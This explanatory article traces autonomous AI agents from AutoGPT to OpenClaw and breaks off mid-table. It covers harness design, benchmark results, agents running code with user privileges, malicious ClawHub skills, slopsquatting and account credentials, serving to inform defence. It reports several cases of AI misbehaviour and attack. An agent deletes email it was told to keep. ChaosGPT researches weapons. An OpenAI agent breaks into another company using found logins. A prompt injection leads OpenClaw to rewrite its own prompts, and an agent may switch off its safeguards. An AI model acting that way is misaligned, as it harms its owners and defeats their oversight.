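# Autonomous AI agents that run code and act online for their users, from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

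## What AutoGPT was, how such agents work and what has changed since

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next, in pursuit of a goal. Language models, which most people know from chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text in reply. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a refund usually gets a draft letter, and still has to find the address, attach the receipt and send it. An agent can do those things too, because other software acts on the model's output.

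The harness is the ordinary program code around the model that builds its input, carries out the actions it chooses and applies any limits. The model can act only by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this message to this address", which the harness then carries out. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. If the harness holds the principal's passwords, a shop or mail server will generally treat the agent's actions as the principal's own.

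AutoGPT, a free program from March 2023, worked badly but made this design popular. OpenClaw, which dates from late 2025, uses much the same design with far more capable models, as do the coding and browsing agents that AI companies now sell. AutoGPT is simple enough that its parts are easy to see.

### AutoGPT's release and its commands

Toran Bruce Richards uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). Richards ran Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that wanted to apply techniques from video games to other software. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the language model behind AutoGPT, earlier in March. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's GitHub page to 16 March, so Richards may have been working on it for two weeks before the public saw it.

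BabyAGI, a rival from the same weeks written by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was simpler than AutoGPT. Kahn notes that Nakajima's original version did not execute its own responses. It had a model and a loop but no way to act until other developers added one.

AutoGPT could act from the start, and within two days it could act much more generally. On 1 April Richards announced on Twitter that it could now write and run Python scripts, which he said would let it "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* reproduces the tweet. The demonstrations were more modest. In one that Digital Trends described, AutoGPT added tests to a small mathematics library, ran them, found and corrected a misspelling of "radius", and ran the tests again. This was useful debugging, but AutoGPT was not fixing its own code.

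A GitHub user, choonkeat (2023), saved a copy of the prompt and the code behind it on 4 April. The prompt listed 18 commands the model could use. With them, the model could search Google, browse a website, read, write, append to and delete files, and store notes in a long-term memory. It could also start another agent, give it a task and exchange messages with it, have code reviewed or improved, run a Python file, and declare the task complete. Running a Python file matters more than the other 17 commands together, because a Python program can do nearly anything that the user's privileges on the computer allow. A later version of the list had 20 commands, including ones for copying whole code projects from the internet and sending a tweet.

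The code that carried out these commands was short. In the copy that choonkeat saved, one function compares the command's name with each known name in turn. If the name is "delete_file", the function passes the file name that the model supplied to the routine that deletes files. If the name is unknown, the model receives an error message. The function doesn't check whether the action serves the goal or whether the user would have wanted it.

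### Asking first, and continuous mode

AutoGPT relied on the user to check its actions. The spring 2023 instructions for Auto-GPT, as the project then spelled its name, describe a pause between actions, when the user typed "y" to authorize the next command, "n" to quit, or a comment for the model to read. A request that the user confirm an action before the harness carries it out is called an approval prompt. Even then, the user could skip some of these prompts by typing "y -5", which authorized the next five commands before anyone could know what they would be.

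Continuous mode removed the pause. AutoGPT's still-published documentation for the original program advises against using this mode and warns that the program may run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Those are out-of-authorization actions, meaning actions that an agent is technically able to take but its principal did not authorize, whether or not they cause harm. The documentation also lists an option to stop a continuous run after a fixed number of steps.

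Even with the pause in place, the model had no command for asking the user a question, and its prompt listed "No user assistance" as a constraint. A person watching the screen could step in, but otherwise the model had to guess what an ambiguous goal meant.

The best-known run of AutoGPT in continuous mode was a stunt called ChaosGPT, described in Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*. A user gave the program goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device from 1961. It then started a second agent, running on the older GPT-3.5 model, to do more research. That agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it otherwise. ChaosGPT went back to searching, and its only effect on the world was two tweets posted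 to an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributes this limited effect to a lack of both intelligence and means. Intelligence was probably the tighter limit, because AutoGPT could by then write and run programs.

### The loop in one task

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, follows the loop through a single small task. The poster copied the prompt and ran it through GPT-4 by hand, with some corrections along the way. The trace is therefore a reconstruction rather than a log from AutoGPT, though the order of events is the same.

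1. The user sets a goal, here to write a short story about flowers.
2. The harness builds the prompt, which is the text that the model will read. It contains the goal, the constraints, the 20 commands with the details each one needs, and an order to reply only in JSON, a rigid text format that a program can read without guesswork.
3. GPT-4 replies with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and exactly one command: search Google for "types of flowers and their meanings". So far nothing has happened outside the model.
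4. The harness runs the search. In AutoGPT's default mode it would first wait for the user's "y".
5. The harness adds the result to the context, the text that the model reads at each step. The result here is a list of roses and their meanings, with white for purity and yellow for jealousy.
6. The harness sends the longer text back and requests the next command. GPT-4 now chooses to start a second agent, whose job is to invent story ideas, and the cycle repeats until the model chooses "task complete".

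Later agents all use variations of these steps. The model starts afresh with each call, and its only information about the task is what the context contains. It appears to persist between calls because the harness keeps sending the record back.

In the same trace, GPT-4's first plan ended with sending the finished story to the user "via tweet", though the user had not asked for it to be published. The list had a command for tweeting but none for handing over a result, so the model planned to tweet the story.

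### Limited context, memory files and wake-ups

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at one time. AutoGPT's prompt stated a limit of about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save important information immediately. A few web pages could fill that space. The harness then had to leave some text out, and the model could no longer use what was omitted.

Memory files are one remedy. The agent writes notes to disk or a database, and the harness loads some of them back later. AutoGPT could use Pinecone, a database that finds stored passages by similarity of meaning, so that only the notes that seemed relevant went back into the context. This fails if the model didn't save the right thing or the search doesn't find it. With most types of storage, AutoGPT also wiped the memory every time it started, so a new run usually had no notes from the previous one.

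Later harnesses added context compaction. When a session approaches the context limit, the harness has the model summarise the older part and replaces the original text with the summary. A coding session can run for many hours this way. But the model chooses what to keep while it is in the middle of a task, and it can leave out instructions that still apply. Suppose the user said at the start, "show me the list before you delete anything". Two hundred steps later, that sentence is a small part of a record mostly about files, errors and half-finished work. If the summary omits it, the agent carries on without the rule, and the user may see no sign of the change. One OpenClaw user blamed this kind of omission when her agent deleted email that she had told it to leave alone until she approved. It is safer to keep standing rules outside the conversation, in text that the harness inserts at every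 step, though the model may still fail to follow them.

AutoGPT ran only when its user started it, and stopped when the task ended or the user quit. An always-on agent also wakes on a schedule. At set intervals, the harness sends the model a standing instruction, such as to check the inbox and deal with anything urgent, and the loop starts without the user. Together with lasting memory files, these scheduled wake-ups make the agent closer to a background service than a tool that a person uses. They also mean that hours may pass between the principal's last instruction and the action that supposedly follows from it.

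### Why AutoGPT mostly failed

Early reviews of AutoGPT were negative. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi reported in spring 2023 that the program got distracted, got caught in loops and left tasks half-finished, and that its successes were mostly things GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do anyway. He noted a partial exception for market research, which some users found faster with AutoGPT. Will Knight of *Wired* asked it to find a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the correct one.

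The loop explains much of this. If the record of a failed attempt drops out of the context, the model faces the same situation as before and is likely to choose the same action again. The agent can lose track of its goal in the same way, as results displace the goal from the context. Invented facts do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, where the user might catch them, because the agent may write an invented fact into a file, read the file ten steps later and treat it as evidence.

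Errors also compound over long tasks. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the steps are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail, an agent will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors, as AutoGPT did with the misspelt "radius", so the formula underestimates their success rate. But it shows why a modest improvement in the model can make an agent much more reliable.

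Cost was another problem. OpenAI charged for every call to GPT-4, at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words). A full context of 4,000 words cost about 16 cents to send, and the agent had to resend it at every step, so a hundred steps cost about $16, excluding output. If the context kept growing, a run with twice as many steps cost about four times as much. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk these programs posed.

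Some of the waste came from bad design. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* found that AutoGPT apparently put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice, and that it started helper agents without giving them the results they needed. In the flower task, GPT-4 wrote a Python program to find the highest of eight ratings that were already in its prompt. Removing the helper agents cut the number of model calls nearly in half.

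In November 2023, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested agents more carefully, using 466 questions that are easy for people but require several steps of searching, reading and calculating. One requires finding the enrolment figure for a particular clinical trial on a government website. People answered 92% correctly, taking about 6 minutes over the simplest questions and 17 over the hardest. GPT-4 scored 15% when the researchers chose its tools by hand. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, was slow, and the researchers called its results disappointing. One of them worked at AutoGPT, so hostility is unlikely to explain that judgment.

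Later papers report broadly similar figures for AutoGPT. *OpenHands* (2024), which presents a platform for coding agents, lists AutoGPT with GPT-4 Turbo at 13.2% on 53 questions of the easiest level. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on another agent framework, lists AutoGPT at 15.05% on the easiest level, 0.63% on the middle one and zero on the hardest, compared with 9.68%, 1.89% and zero for GPT-4 without AutoGPT. The loop may therefore have helped a little with short tasks, but it seems to have hurt on questions that took more than about five steps, where an agent should be most useful.

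### What later models changed

Scores were much higher two years later. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored 64.8% on GAIA in its high-effort setting. The best score on a later leaderboard, on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, is 79.2%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because these runs did not all use the same questions or tools as the 2023 ones.

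*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* suggests that agents have improved since AutoGPT mainly because of better models rather than better harnesses. It tested many models in the same harness and some models in two. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one harness and 49.7% in the other, while changing the model within a single harness moved the score from about 30% to nearly 65%. The effort setting also made a large difference for some models. Claude Opus 4 scored only 30.3% without the high setting, though OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did slightly worse on high effort than on low. Both harnesses were modern, so the comparison cannot show how a current model would perform in the AutoGPT of 2023.

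High GAIA scores are limited evidence about agents because Mialon and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that would change anything on a website, such as posting a comment or booking a meeting. An agent can score well on GAIA and still mishandle its owner's calendar. The most accurate system on Princeton's leaderboard scored 0.75 out of 1 for consistency across repeated runs, so it could still handle the same request differently on another day.

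METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long.

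These figures refer to the time a person would need for a task, and the model may take much less. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, too many to leave it alone with anything valuable. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure is best taken as a lower bound. The GPT-4 figure helps explain AutoGPT's failures. Users asked it to do market research and run whole businesses, but GPT-4 had only an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person about three and a half minutes.

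### The agents in use now

Coding agents are AutoGPT's most direct descendants. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a project's files, install other software the project needs, run the tests and try again when a test fails. Programming suits this loop unusually well because a failing test quickly gives the model text showing that something is wrong.

Browser and desktop agents use the same screens a person does. The harness gives the model a screenshot or the text of a page, and the model replies with a click or text to type. Developers therefore don't have to build a separate connection to every service. This approach also means the agent often works in a browser where its owner is already logged in. The agent then holds the owner's credentials, meaning any password, session cookie, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is acting, without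 needing to know the password itself.

OpenClaw is the best-known always-on personal agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, launched it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026, after Anthropic objected to the resemblance to "Claude", and changed the name to OpenClaw a few days later. It is free, and anyone can read and change its code. It runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server, and the owner writes to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Owners choose which model it uses, and most connect a commercial one.

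Most of OpenClaw's parts would be familiar to someone who used AutoGPT in 2023. It has the same loop, can run commands and browse the web, and keeps its memory in plain text files. But it runs for longer and can reach more. Its memory files last from one session to the next, a timer wakes it at intervals, and its owner can connect it to email, calendars and other accounts. Owners can also install skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code, many of them from strangers. In 2023, thezvi wrote that AutoGPT was harmless for now because it rarely finished anything. Apart from the approval prompt, few of AutoGPT's limits kept the model away from the user's files, and a model that does finish tasks can do much more with the same access.

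## Running code and installing software with the user's privileges

When a model outputs a request to run a Python script or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), the harness has the operating system start a process, which is a running copy of a program. What a process may do depends mainly on which user it belongs to, and a new process normally belongs to the same user as the program that started it. Because the user started the harness and the harness started the script, the script has the user's privileges, meaning it can read, change and execute whatever the operating system allows that user's programs to.

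A script that runs with the user's privileges can read the files the user can open, whether the user or a model wrote it. These may include tax returns and the keys that developers keep in their home folders for logging in to other computers. The script can also use programs in which the user is already logged in, such as a command-line tool for a code-hosting site, without knowing the password. Some systems add a check. macOS, for instance, asks the user before a program first opens the Documents folder, but the answer generally also covers scripts that the program starts later.

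An agent can also cause this kind of harm by mistake, without an attacker. If it runs a clean-up script that names the wrong folder, the script will delete that folder as long as the user has permission to delete it.

### Accounts, containers and cloud machines

How much a script can reach depends on the account the agent runs in. A program in an ordinary account on a personal computer can't change the operating system or open other users' private files, but it can reach the owner's documents, photographs and browser data, which are usually all in that account. An agent with a separate account can reach far less, unless the owner copies things into it.

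An administrator account also gives the agent access to the rest of the machine, including other people's files, the security settings and the logs that might show what went wrong. Operating systems usually ask for a password or confirmation before a program uses this access. If the owner turns that prompt off so the agent can work overnight, every script can access the whole computer without approval.

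A container isolates a program's files and processes from the rest of the owner's system. A script inside it can reach only the folders and network connections that the owner has shared with the container. Even if the script runs as root, the account with unlimited rights, it does not automatically have those rights outside the container. But the owner of a personal agent usually puts credentials in the container too, so that the agent can do useful work. If one of them opens an email account, the script can get into that account, even though it cannot reach files that were not shared, such as holiday photographs.

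A rented cloud machine holds none of the owner's personal files unless the owner puts them there, but it has other risks. It runs day and night, often has a public internet address, and may hold a key to the owner's cloud account. If that key has broad enough permissions, a script can use it to delete the data on the owner's other cloud machines or rent expensive new ones on the owner's account.

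### Why a code tool undoes the other limits

If a developer had removed AutoGPT's command for deleting files but left the one that runs Python, the model could still have deleted a file with one line of Python, because the operating system would have allowed it. Similarly, without a command for sending tweets, the model could still have sent one from a script if the script could reach the internet and a key for the account was on the disk.

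A model can work around a missing tool without bad intentions. If a user asks for more disk space and the harness offers no delete tool, the model may write a script to delete files, as a programmer would. A list of narrow tools is a real limit only when none of them runs code. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar and draft replies can't delete a folder. Coding agents can't do their job without a tool that runs code, since running code is most of what they are for.

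Approval prompts have the same problem. A user can easily judge a request to delete a named file, but can hardly judge a request to run "cleanup.py" without opening the file and reading it.

The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this rule is hard to apply to agents. The developer of a phone app writes a fixed program for a fixed purpose and chooses its permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can check whether the app needs them. An agent writes new programs as it goes, so there is no finished program to check when the owner grants the permissions.

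Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying the work is done. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read the page but not write on it. The right permissions depend on each request, and software would have to work them out before the agent acts. They treat this as an open research problem. In the meantime, the easiest choice for an owner is to grant broad permissions at installation and leave them in place.

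### The audit of OpenClaw's code

The harness is itself a program with bugs. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw's harness, which they call the runtime. They describe OpenClaw and two similar agents, Nanobot and PicoClaw, as complete programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Data moves in stages through different parts of the code, which build the prompt, interpret the model's reply, pick the tool, load skills, write to memory, contact the network and check permissions.

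According to Zhang and colleagues' description of how these agents are designed, each of these stages runs with the same privileges as the whole agent, though they tested only OpenClaw. A mistake in the code that writes notes to memory can therefore be as serious as one in the code that runs commands. Web browsers limit the damage from bugs in the code that interprets web pages by running it in separate processes with few privileges.

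They started with 602 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, that OpenClaw's maintainers issued between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Dropping those for which they could not recover the fix or any code to scan left 446, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest group, with 77 advisories, covered ways to bypass a check on whether a user was allowed to do something. Another 31 covered flaws that let a request reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 covered flaws that let outside text become part of a command. The total partly reflects how many people were examining OpenClaw in those months, and publishing flaws makes a project look worse than one that doesn't disclose them.

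Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for risky patterns, could have found these flaws. With their standard rules, Semgrep detected 21.7% of the 217 most recent flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. The researchers then wrote 47 new rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, using only advisories from before April, and detection rose to 66.8% and 75.1%, respectively. The scoring was generous, since a warning anywhere in a file that the fix later changed counted as a detection.

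The new rules also produced many false alarms. Together, the two tools produced more than 7,000 warnings on OpenClaw's code as it stood on 5 June. The researchers checked 50 by hand and judged six (12%) to be correct. That sample is too small to estimate how many flaws remained, but it means someone would have to read many warnings to find them.

A fault in the harness can also defeat precautions elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harmless skill does not protect the user if the harness runs its set-up code before checking permissions. One of the disclosed flaws could insert a folder's name into the model's standing instructions.

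### Packages, including ones that don't exist

Agents frequently install software. For example, when a test fails because a library is missing, the model outputs a request for it and the harness runs a package manager, which downloads code from a public registry. The main registries here are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Packages often require other packages, so one request can install code from dozens of people the user has never heard of.

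This code may run before anyone can inspect it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that a package on npm can include a "postinstall" step, which runs automatically during installation. The paper also describes an attack from early 2026 on Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. The attacker stole a maintainer's npm publishing credentials and released a malicious version under the library's real name. That version reached machines running OpenClaw, where an agent would have installed it by requesting the correct package.

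An agent may also try to install a package that has never existed, because its language model made up a plausible name. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and upload malicious code under it. This is called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It adapts "typosquatting", the older trick of registering a common misspelling.

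Later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!*, which Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) ran that study's prompts on newer models to compare them with its 2024 baseline, and the title gives the conclusion. In August 2026, Raj and Sahu's *Names Can Hurt* tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented package names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding requests and 40 to 73% on prompts the researchers had designed as bait.

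The figures for routine requests better reflect everyday use, and they are low enough that a person who reads each package name before installing it would catch most of the invented ones. But an agent may install hundreds of packages without anyone reading their names. Even at 1% per request, 300 requests would produce about three invented names.

Checking that a package exists is a weak defence on its own, because it lets through any name an attacker has registered and blocks only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check, a statistical classifier that uses ten features of the package's name and registry record.

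### Skills and tool servers

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The harness normally gives the model only a short description of each installed skill, and loads the full instructions into the context when a description seems to fit the task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and found code files in only about 10% of them. Skills without code files can still direct a capable agent to run commands.

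*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's full privileges. The skill can also use whatever the agent is logged in to. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a malicious skill hands over complete control of the agent's identity, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* adds that OpenClaw can search for skills and install them by itself, so the owner may not have chosen the skill.

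Tool servers are programs that offer an agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many owners install a tool server on the same computer as the agent, where it usually runs with the same rights as any other program they start. Liu and colleagues contrast tool servers with skills by saying that the servers' code runs on machines someone else administers, but this is true only of remote servers. A remote server can't read the owner's disk directly, though it receives whatever the agent sends it and returns text for the model to read.

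### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers began using ClawHub within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. In the best-known early count, *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Koi sells protection against such software, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but it published the names of the skills it counted.

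Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation and offered something ordinary, such as summaries of YouTube videos or a tracker for a cryptocurrency wallet. The documentation listed a "prerequisite" program to install first, which was actually the malware. The skill itself could be little more than a text file with a malicious link. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data, keys for logging in to other computers, files from common folders and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

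A few skills worked differently. One, presented as a weather tool, sent an outside address a copy of the file where OpenClaw stored its keys. Two for a betting site appeared to work as described, but a line deep in the code gave an attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search.

Several groups have since made their own counts of malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest, based on a copy of ClawHub from 20 April 2026. The researchers' scanner flagged 2,473 skills as suspicious. They ran these in isolation, reviewed them by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious.

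| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, two other registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

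The share of malicious skills on ClawHub probably did fall, because the marketplace grew quickly and its operators removed many bad skills. The size of the fall is uncertain because Koi's second figure is a running total that may include skills already removed, and the 206 in Koc and colleagues' data are automatic verdicts that no person had checked for that release. The counts also rest on different definitions of "malicious" and different ways of handling copies. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate scan in which researchers confirmed only 76 malicious skills by hand and did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged.

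A small number of people account for most of the malicious uploads. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count by the security company Antiy of at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. At the time, publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. An attacker could upload hundreds of near-identical skills with little effort, so the number of skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers or victims.

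Download figures don't help users much in judging whether a skill is safe, either. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration in which researchers published a poisoned skill and exploited weaknesses in the marketplace to make it look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

ClawHub now runs each skill through three scanners, and a language model weighs their results to reach a verdict. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenClaw's own foundation, found that the scanners rarely agree. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a warning from just one. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious. SkillSpector, which examines what a skill's instructions would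 have an agent do, flagged only 14 of those 206, but about three quarters of the 25,504 skills given the milder verdict of "suspicious".

The disagreement makes sense, since the scanners look for different things. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a skill for editing PowerPoint files. Its instructions require a backup after each edit, which seems sensible, and its backup script uploads a file to a server, as many legitimate scripts do. Someone would have to read the instructions and the script together to notice that the skill sends every presentation the user edits to a stranger.

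By 15 July 2026, only 23 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed could still be identified in the registry, 19 of them labelled malicious and four suspicious. The registries that Liu and colleagues studied removed all 157 skills that the team had confirmed. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't uninstall it from computers that already have it.

### Changes that outlast a session

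Closing an agent's chat window stops the loop but may not stop everything the loop has set up. A start-up entry makes the operating system launch a program whenever the computer starts or the user logs in, and a scheduled task makes it launch one at set times. An ordinary account can usually create both for itself without administrator rights, so an agent running under that account can too.

This can happen innocently. A user asks an agent to watch the price of a flight, and the agent writes a script and schedules it to run every ten minutes. The user books the flight and forgets about the script. Six months later it is still running with the user's privileges, perhaps using a key that the user no longer remembers granting. Malware uses the same scheduling tools to survive a restart, and deleting the skill that installed it does not remove the scheduled task.

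A change to an agent's memory files can affect later sessions without any program running, because the model treats the files' contents as prior knowledge. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each one or when it should expire. Skills could also write to this memory directly. The model could therefore read a false note about where to send invoices weeks later and mistake it for something the user had said.

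Changes to an agent's settings can also last, and an agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to turn off its own safeguards. MITRE describes a prompt injection demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which text on a web page led OpenClaw to run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it orders. Some of the malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) planted further hidden skills for the same purpose.

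*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists extensions, stored notes and logs among the places where a compromise can persist. An owner who suspects a compromise has to check all of these, as well as start-up entries and scheduled tasks. The owner also has to replace the credentials, because an attacker can use a stolen key from another computer. After a serious infection, rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is often quicker than making sure that nothing was missed.

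### Open control panels and the AutoGPT Platform flaw

Some of the worst exposures had little to do with language models. Users can manage OpenClaw through a control panel in a web browser. MITRE reports that in January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of these panels open to the internet. The researcher could use them to read the credentials for connected services, give the agents instructions by chat, and obtain root access inside the container.

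TechRadar reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, found more than 21,000 publicly reachable copies of OpenClaw, many of them using unencrypted connections. A reachable copy may still require a password, so strangers could not necessarily take over all of them.

Before version 2026.1.29, a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over an owner's agent, even if the panel was kept off the internet. According to MITRE, the attacker could then change a setting to disable the approval prompts and run commands on the computer itself, outside the container.

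AutoGPT had a similar problem. The project has grown from the 2023 program into the AutoGPT Platform, a server on which people build and run agents. OSV's *CVE-2026-24780* (2026), an entry dated 29 January 2026 in a public database of software flaws, describes how any logged-in user could run their own Python code on that server. The developers had marked a component for installing new code as disabled, but the server did not check the mark before running the component.

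The default settings made this worse because anyone who could reach a self-hosted server could normally register an account, so the login requirement kept out very few people. If the operator had closed registration, an attacker needed an existing account. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10. Version 0.6.44 of the platform's beta release fixed it.

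## Acting through the user's own accounts

An agent's operating-system privileges cover one computer. The credentials its owner has given it determine what it can do elsewhere. These may include a stored password, a logged-in browser session, an OAuth token or an API key. Each gives the service slightly different evidence of who is acting, and the owner has to revoke each in a different way.

### Passwords and logged-in sessions

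The simplest way to let an agent use an account is to give it the password. The owner saves the password in a file or pastes it into a chat, and the agent enters it on the login page. The service receives a correct password, as it does when the owner logs in. The agent can then do nearly everything the owner can, usually including changing the password and locking the owner out. Many services also ask for a one-time code, which stops an agent that has only the password but not one that can open the inbox where the code arrives.

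To withdraw the agent's access, the owner has to change the password. Some services keep existing sessions open after a password change, so the owner may also need to sign out on all devices. If the owner used the same password on other sites, the old password still works there.

A browser agent often doesn't need its user's password. After a login, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in for every page. When an agent works in its user's browser, the browser sends the same cookie from the same computer, and the cookie doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the click. Some sites ask for the password again before they transfer money or change security settings, but this helps little if the browser fills in the password automatically.

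A session may last a few minutes at a bank or several months on a social network. Closing the agent doesn't end the session, so the owner has to log out on the site. If malware might have copied the session cookie, the owner should use the site's option to sign out everywhere, because a copied cookie often works on another computer.

### OAuth tokens and API keys

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to part of an account without revealing the password. When a user clicks "Connect Gmail" in an agent's settings, the agent's software sends the browser to Google with a list of scopes, each of which is a set of actions the agent would be allowed to take. After the user logs in, Google shows a consent screen that names the program and the access it wants. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a string that the harness attaches to every later request.

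Google's servers check the token with each request and refuse anything outside its scopes, so no text a model generates can override the limit. In *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes"*, a post on Google's cloud forum, a developer got that error when trying to send an email with a narrowly scoped token.

Access tokens usually expire within about an hour, but the program normally also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Its access can therefore last for months.

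The user can revoke the agent's access in the Google account's settings or disconnect Gmail on the agent's side. ChatGPT connects to Gmail through OAuth, and OpenAI says that disconnecting stops any monitoring of the mailbox but does not automatically delete existing chats or saved memories, which may still contain what the model read. OpenAI also warns in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* that setting ChatGPT to ask for approval more often does not revoke the access that Google has already granted.

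An API key is a string that a service issues so that programs can use the service without a person logging in. The program sends the key with each request, and the service looks up the account it belongs to. Using a key usually requires no consent screen or one-time code, and many keys never expire. Some services let the owner restrict a key to certain actions, while others issue one key that can do almost anything the account can, including run up charges. The owner can revoke access by deleting the key at the service. But people often put the same key in several programs, and deleting it breaks all of them, so old keys tend to stay active.

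### Why the service can't tell user from agent

A credential identifies an account, not the person or program using it. A password works for the account's owner, for a secretary who has it on a note and for an agent that reads it from a file. It also works for an agent with no right to use it. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent after one of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, cites a report that the agent entered four services with logins it had found online.

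Services have some clues that an agent is using an account. An agent running in a data centre connects from the data centre's address and may click faster than a person could, but one running in its owner's browser connects from the owner's usual address. Some agents' software includes its name in each request, though the technology doesn't require this. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that allegedly hid that it was an agent.

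OAuth gives the service more information about where a request came from. Google issues a separate token to each program, so it can tell that a request came through ChatGPT rather than from the user's phone. But Google can't tell from the token whether the user wanted a particular email sent. The recipient usually knows even less, because the message comes from the user's address and looks like any other.

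### The mailbox behind one flight confirmation

Suppose someone connects Gmail to an agent and types, "find my flight confirmation". The agent needs to read one message. Google publishes a list of the Gmail scopes that a program can request, and none of them is limited to one sender or one topic. The most relevant ones are these:

| Gmail scope | What it allows | Is it enough for the task? |
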